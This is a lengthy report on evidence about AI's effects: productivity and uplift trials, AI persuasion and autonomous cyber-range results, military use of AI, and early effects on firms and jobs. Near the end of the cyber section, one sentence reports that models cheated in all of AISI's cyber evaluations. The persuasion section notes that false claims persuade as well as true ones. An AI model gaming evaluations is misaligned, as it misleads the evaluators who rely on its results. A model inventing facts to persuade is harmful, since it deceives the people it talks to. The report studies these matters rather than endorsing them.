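| Programmers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
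|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the originals, second experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new ones, second experiment | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably helped more than these estimates indicate, because the programmers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

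If AI cuts half of a programmer's jobs from 20 hours to two and doesn't affect the others, but the programmer submits only the others, the trial will find no effect. One participant told METR about avoiding jobs with almost exactly those times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Some programmers ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, so METR couldn't tell how long a single task had taken.

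The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

METR is considering several other designs. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would stop programmers from choosing their tasks but would lose the realism of their own projects. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but the keenest AI users would be even less likely to sign up for that. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI shows how much they value it, but the first trial gives reason not to treat that as a measure of how much faster it makes them.

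### Other office work

Studies outside programming mostly found gains too. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises several from the first years of chatbots. AI saved a lot of time on professional writing, especially for weaker writers. Customer-support staff became 14% to 15% more productive on average, and novices 34%, though that study compared staff as a company gradually introduced the tool, rather than assigning it at random. AI helped consultants with some tasks but worsened their results on others.

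A larger trial, published in 2025 by Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft and her colleagues, gave a random selection of about 7,000 office workers at 66 companies access to Microsoft's Copilot. After three months, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week than the comparison group. But the researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people did. An employee with two spare hours can't easily take over a colleague's duties or cancel a meeting that other people want, so a bigger change may have to wait until a company reorganises. At the time, Copilot used GPT-4-era models, which could do much less on their own than current agents.

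### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology is probably where people worry most about AI as the "malicious mentor" that Mitre described to the Senate. Models already beat experts on some written tests of biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that knowledge helps beginners do practical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus.

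The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The internet-only group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, so the trial measured what LLMs add to ordinary research. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and ran without the usual safety filters. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks of the trial. The people judging the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

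Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, the main outcome. This difference is too small to show that LLMs made people worse, since two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

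The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The researchers then combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Still, the LLM group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more of its members completed the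 step.

The trial therefore neither shows a useful effect nor rules out one large enough to worry a government, since the interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The result does make a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, unlikely for beginners using those models.

The participants' habits suggest why the benefit was modest. Forty per cent of the LLM group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and those who used LLMs more didn't do better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source, and manual skills are often easier to learn by watching somebody than by reading even good instructions.

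Better models, or beginners with more practice using them, could produce a different result. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone acting alone would also have to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and could comment on its design but had no authority over it.

### Champions and fundraisers

Persuasion is easier to test because a model can do it entirely through text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at Oxford or at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

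In the first three experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned person or AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuading models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 2026).

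The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI beat them by 4.6 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). AI also beat 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held at least 10,000 such conversations, by 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5).

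AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. AI led coached debaters by 4.1 points when its speed and length were not restricted. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, the gap was 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The human persuaders in the experiments couldn't paste in text or type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues had good reasons for these rules, including keeping AI-written text out of the human group, but a real campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The results may therefore overstate AI's lead over a well-organised human team.

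Persuasion depended on how many factual claims the persuader made over the conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A campaigner who didn't care about accuracy would therefore lose little by using a model that invents facts.

In the fourth experiment, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, which is the basis for the headline that AI was "more than 3x" as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is not, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

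Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared by the time the researchers offered people a second bonus. A political campaign would therefore have to reach voters close to the election or talk to them repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. It would also have to persuade people to chat for 15 minutes without paying them.

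### Simulated break-ins

AISI tests hacking by building simulated computer networks, called ranges, and measuring how far a model gets in attacking one by itself. These are not trials of uplift, because no people take part. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Epoch AI explains that some people confused the two versions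 and so thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so luck alone could explain the apparent doubling. The newer version also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

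These networks were much easier to attack than a well-run company's. They had no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which models solved the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says the range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault cut short its twelfth, according to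 Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company, including having no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI had turned off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

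Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the simulation is little reassurance for a small firm that has no security team.

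In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so researchers have to check what a model did before they count a success.

### Dangerous skills and skilled work

AI seems most likely to give ordinary people a dangerous skill when it does the work for them. A fundraiser who can't argue could let Claude write every message, while a beginner in a laboratory had to do the physical work themselves. Hacking is closer to persuasion, since the Astra models worked without human help inside the range. An attacker would still have to choose a target, get access to it and find a model that didn't refuse.

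That last obstacle may soon disappear, since open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only months on hacking tests. But AISI cautioned in July that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

Another possible explanation for the weak result in biology is that the models were older. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, before any of the persuasion experiments began and more than a year before the Zero Energy results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a range that a model released months later solved every time, so a null result from 2025 is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Repeating the biology trial with current models and several times as many people would help separate the two explanations.

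The canvassers are the clearest case of skilled workers whom AI might replace. The researchers paid them £140 an hour, and a model did better at the same task. But the task was a text conversation with a stranger, while fundraisers also knock on doors and look after regular donors. In METR's experiments, programmers still chose the jobs and judged whether the results were good enough. An employer can't tell from a trial of single tasks how many people it could do without, and if Jones is right about weak links, people who do the remaining tasks may even earn more.

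## How armed forces use AI now

Armed forces use AI every day, but they seldom set up the comparison groups needed to measure its effects. They use it for office work, decision support and autonomy in weapons. In decision support, software gathers, ranks or proposes options, while a person formally makes the decision. In an autonomous weapon, a machine finds or follows a target with little or no human help. Only office work depends mainly on LLMs, so the number of soldiers who use chatbots is very weak evidence about the use of AI in drones.

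| Use | Typical task | Main kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | summarise a policy, draft a contract | LLMs |
| Decision support | find vehicles in satellite pictures, match weapons to targets | image recognition and planning software, with LLMs added recently |
| Autonomy in weapons | steer a drone over the last few hundred metres | small image-recognition networks, radar and fixed rules |

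### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by the end of August. Its version of ChatGPT is for unclassified work such as summarising policy documents and drafting contract papers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for writing memos, slides and award packages, though some thought it was closer to an ordinary commercial product than a "military force multiplier".

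All the user figures come from Pentagon officials. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) also quotes his estimate that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump's second term began. But the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had already given the 1.7 million figure at the end of June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Shortly after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher number from another official. The portal can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

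This is very fast adoption, probably because people can try a chatbot without reorganising their unit. The figures don't measure how much time people save or how often they pass on a mistake. The gain may be as modest as it was in Microsoft's trial of Copilot. Staff have also built more than 100,000 custom agents, but that total includes any that their makers tried once and abandoned.

Edwards describes a pilot in which AI agents do some of the compliance work for the department's security approval of new software. Approval can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The agents could speed up one of the slowest parts of deployment, though an official would still have to accept the risk.

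### Commercial models on secret networks

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a smaller company called Reflection. The companies will run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz, which covered the announcement before Oracle was added, gives two examples of how the AI could be used, which are planning operations and targeting weapons more precisely.

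Nobody outside the department knows how much the companies' models do on those networks. In September, Mazol still said the Pentagon was going to extend frontier models to secret and top-secret systems. His superior, Emil Michael, told a conference in May that warfighting was the main focus of the department's AI work, ahead of intelligence and office tasks, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). The user figures, however, suggest that office work is still by far the most common use.

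A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. The companies would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked.

### The dispute with Anthropic

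Anthropic is missing from the May list because it and the Pentagon could not agree on how the military could use Claude. The company signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That September, the department insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

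The Pentagon holds that once it has bought a technology, a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations it can be used for. Michael pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all accepted those terms. The list of forbidden uses he gave the Senate was longer than the two in the petition and included directing interceptions, so he may have been describing Anthropic's terms before the company made concessions.

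Amodei accepts that the military must make operational decisions but says the two exceptions cover broad kinds of use. He also argues that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

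- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found that the company had no hidden access to models running on national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* adds that, days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology.
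- **Washington.** On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. They ruled that a company's motives don't matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

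The Washington court reads the law so broadly that it could cover nearly every AI company, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

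The Cipher Brief reports that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, has accepted a revised contract that drops the "any lawful use" wording and restricts the processing of data on American citizens.

Falling model prices have not made Claude easy for the Pentagon to replace. Maven, the military's main targeting platform, was using Claude, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after blacklisting Anthropic, because Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

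### From sensor data to a strike

The American software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes most of the steps by which it turns raw data into a proposed strike:

1. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals.
2. Image-recognition software, which has learned from millions of labelled pictures, looks for objects such as vehicles and missile launchers.
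3. The screen shows possible targets in yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue.
4. Another program proposes which aircraft or launcher should attack each target, and with which munition.
5. A person accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Palantir says that people select and approve every target.
6. After the attack, users record the result.

Steps 2 and 4 don't need an LLM. An LLM is more useful for searching intelligence reports, summarising what analysts know about a building or drafting an order. In March, however, the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude had also suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them by importance.

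Human approval is a strong safeguard only if the person approving has the time and information to disagree. The head of the agency that then ran Maven said in March that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people split the review of 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

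Published accuracy figures are scarce and old. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. At those rates, Maven was useful for finding places for an analyst to check, but a commander who fired at everything it marked would have hit many things other than tanks. The software has probably improved since then.

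### What is known about the war with Iran

Stanley said in September that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, also quotes Mazol, who said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so officials seem to count Maven's users in more than one way.

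13,000 targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. Maven could propose that many in roughly 20 minutes at the rate its managers claim, so finding targets probably did not limit the campaign. The number of aircraft and missiles, and of people available to check each strike, must have mattered more.

The total isn't obviously unprecedented either. An official American survey of the 1991 Gulf War counted roughly 40,000 air strikes in 43 days, all without machine learning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the survey counted repeated attacks on the same target and most of the bombs in 1991 were unguided. But the 1991 campaign shows that an air force with enough aircraft and bombs can carry out tens of thousands of strikes without AI. AI may have changed how many staff the work requires and how quickly a new target gets onto the list. Stanley made a narrower claim of this kind in March,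 when he told a Palantir audience that a process he had just demonstrated used to take hours.

The number of targets struck also doesn't show how many were correctly identified. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. In March, The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible and blamed outdated information about the site. The report didn't establish whether AI helped choose the target. Outdated information could mislead a human planner just as easily, but a faster process gives people less time to notice it.

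### Gaza

The most detailed account of AI targeting in Gaza is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. It learned from the phone use, contacts and movements of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar patterns in everyone else. Lavender used ordinary machine learning, of a kind banks use to spot fraud, rather than an LLM.

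The officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and that it was wrong in about 10% of the several hundred cases checked. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 had only a loose connection to militant groups or none. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about five working weeks.

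The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't test either account without the military's records.

The same officers said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times reported, from its own investigation, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Commanders set that limit, and it would have allowed many civilian deaths even if Lavender had never made a mistake. AI could still make such a rule deadlier by identifying thousands of junior suspects whom human analysts would not have had time to find.

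Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. Nobody can tell from that count how many people AI targeting killed, because it doesn't separate deaths in strikes that AI proposed from other deaths.

Israel used LLMs too, mostly for tasks further from the decision to strike. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was almost 200 times what it had been in the week before the 7 October attack. Intelligence staff used such tools to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, and a mistranslated word could still put somebody on a list of suspects.

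### Ukraine

American forces used Maven to pass target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. The more distinctive use of AI in that war is on small drones. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by watching its video, but jamming often cuts the link just before the drone reaches its target. With "last-mile" guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works. A small program on the drone then follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it.

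Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones might then take one or two. Her figures rest largely on Ukrainian accounts rather than a trial, and soldiers may save the better drones for easier shots. These limitations are still unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

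The program needs far less computing power than any LLM and no internet connection. Russia has also fielded drones with automatic guidance. Both armies now also get around radio jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail many kilometres of optical fibre. These improvements have made moving near the front much more dangerous, but neither army has won the war with them.

### Rules and money for autonomous weapons

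The United States permits autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions include systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

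A Ukrainian drone whose pilot has chosen the target would normally count as semi-autonomous under this definition. A drone that searched an area and attacked any tank it found would be autonomous, even if it ran almost the same software.

At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping up with AI targeting and autonomous munitions. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He wants machines that can hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz on their own, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. The mine-hunters would rarely endanger anyone, and the interceptors would have almost no time to wait for a human decision. These are good reasons to set different rules for different weapons, but not to loosen the rules for attacks on people.

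The Pentagon can revise its own directive at any time. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) proposes putting safeguards into the 2027 defence authorisation act, where only Congress could remove them.

The largest change in 2026 was in the amount of money the Pentagon asked for. It wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys uncrewed systems, from $225 million to about $55 billion, or more than 240 times as much. Nearly all of this depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a $53.6 billion request for drones, which appears to be mostly the same money:

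| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software for machines that work together | 4.5 |
| Organisation and staff | 4.3 |

Less than a tenth of the request is for making machines cooperate on their own, and much of the rest would pay for hardware. An existing programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. At that price, $16.9 billion would buy more than five million drones, though the Pentagon also wants larger, more expensive machines.

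Congress had not approved the request by mid-October. The House had passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, mainly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts. The administration wanted $350 billion. The Senate had stalled, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that in November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill, not yet law, with an extra $3 billion for the group. That is about 13 times the group's 2026 budget but only a twentieth of the request. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence subcommittee, thinks Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Michael has suggested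 that the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if Congress refuses the money. Hegseth plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, with its own powers to buy equipment, by October 2027.

### What Chinese records show

China's armed forces publish many of their unclassified tenders. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were fairly young private companies or universities rather than the large state arms makers.

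Records from 2025 refer to LLMs more directly. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Speed doesn't show that the assessments were good, and somebody would still have to check them, as in the US Air Force's experiments.

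Chinese researchers have also used American models. A 2024 paper by a group that included researchers from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. The group adapted the model with about 100,000 military dialogues, a small dataset by industry standards. Meta could not have enforced a requirement that they get its permission.

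These records can't show whether a system works, how many units have it or whether officers trust it. A tender describes what a buyer wanted, and a university paper may describe a prototype that never left the laboratory. The most sensitive projects are missing, so public records may overstate the role of office software and understate that of weapons. China also has no recent combat record to compare with the documents, unlike the United States, Israel and Ukraine, because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

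### Data centres as targets

In early March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's attacks as an example of how a country could weaken a rival's AI by force. It compares data centres to the airfields and carriers on which air power depends, because both stay in one place or can be found. The paper's model also includes electricity, water, chips and skilled workers as possible targets, but it is a diagram of causes with no measured effects.

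The attacks show that a middling power can hit a data centre with a cheap drone while fighting a much stronger country. They don't confirm the theory that great powers would deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, because Amazon's Gulf centres rent computing to ordinary businesses as well as governments, and nobody has shown that Iran was trying to stop a model's development.

A cloud company can usually move work to another region if customers have kept copies of their data there, but secret military systems can run in fewer places. Mazol wants government-owned data centres, computing in priority regions and smaller units in containers close to the fighting. Computers near the front keep working when the enemy cuts long-distance links, but they are also easier to hit.

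### Which predicted changes are visible

The demand for computing is the best-documented change because officials have complained about it. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants staff to use smaller models when those are good enough. Mazol added that the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The administration's reconciliation request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

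AI has probably also sped up parts of military planning and let fewer people handle more targets, judging by the Air Force's experiments and the reports from Iran and Gaza. It is less clear how much faster whole operations become, because missiles are now the weak link, in Jones and Tonetti's terms. Stanley himself worries that the supply system could not support strikes at the Iran war's pace for months or years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also concludes that American operations in 2026 showed munitions stocks were too small.

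AI has not visibly given any armed force a decisive advantage. Both sides in Ukraine use it, and the war has continued. The United States and Israel were far stronger than Iran and Hamas even before adopting LLMs, so even a quick and complete victory would have been weak evidence for AI's importance. A war between similar armies, only one of which had good AI, would be a better test, but no such war has taken place.

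Much of the evidence also comes from people with something to gain. Mazol and Stanley gave their figures while the Pentagon was asking Congress for money, and Palantir's share price depends partly on Maven's reputation. Israel has legal and diplomatic reasons to play down automation, while unnamed officers may exaggerate it or know only part of the system. The most useful records would show how many proposals reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each, and how often a strike hit something other than what the software had identified. Armies could publish such totals without revealing individual targets.

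Better records still wouldn't reveal much about AGI. Maven's image recognition can't plan a campaign, and a drone can follow a patch of pixels without any information about what a tank is for. Neither their successes nor their mistakes show whether general intelligence would be decisive or would fail. The shortages are a better guide to the future, since an AGI would also need missiles, secure computers and accurate information about what is inside a building. It might eventually help to produce these, but at first an army with an AGI would have only the missiles already in stock.

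## Effects on jobs, firms and public security so far

Civilian uses of AI leave better records than military ones. Statistical agencies regularly survey firms, payroll companies can see whom employers hire, and many programmers do their work on public websites. These records make some changes in jobs and firms fairly easy to measure, but it is often much harder to tell whether AI caused them.

### How many firms use AI

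The US Census Bureau runs a nationally representative business survey every two weeks. About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The rate stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

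Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, adoption was only about 9% in mid-2025. When the two series are joined, AI use appears to double in a few months, but much of that jump comes from the new question. Adoption was also growing quickly under the old wording, rising by 68% in the year to September 2025 according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

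Counting the firms that use AI gives small firms the same weight as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it. But 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

About 41% of people in a separate survey said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen. If both surveys are right, at least 9% of workers were using AI at firms that reported no use of it. This supports the argument that some workers adopt AI before their employers do, although minor uses such as tidying an email don't change how a firm works.

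Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share is much lower within any one part of the business. Across firms of all sizes, 12% were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the Census figures are a better guide to ordinary firms.

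ITPro reports that eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's earnings, the same share as in 2025. People may be overestimating their own gains, as METR's programmers did. The gains could also be real without raising profits. For example, if every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim, they may have to pass most of the saving on to customers to stay competitive. Flat earnings are therefore only weak evidence that AI isn't saving work.

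### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how exposed they are to AI and divided them into five groups. They used scores from earlier researchers, who had taken a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks and had GPT-4 rate each task. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of which count fully and four half, would score 0.6. The score estimates what AI could do in a job and doesn't depend on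 whether any employer uses it.

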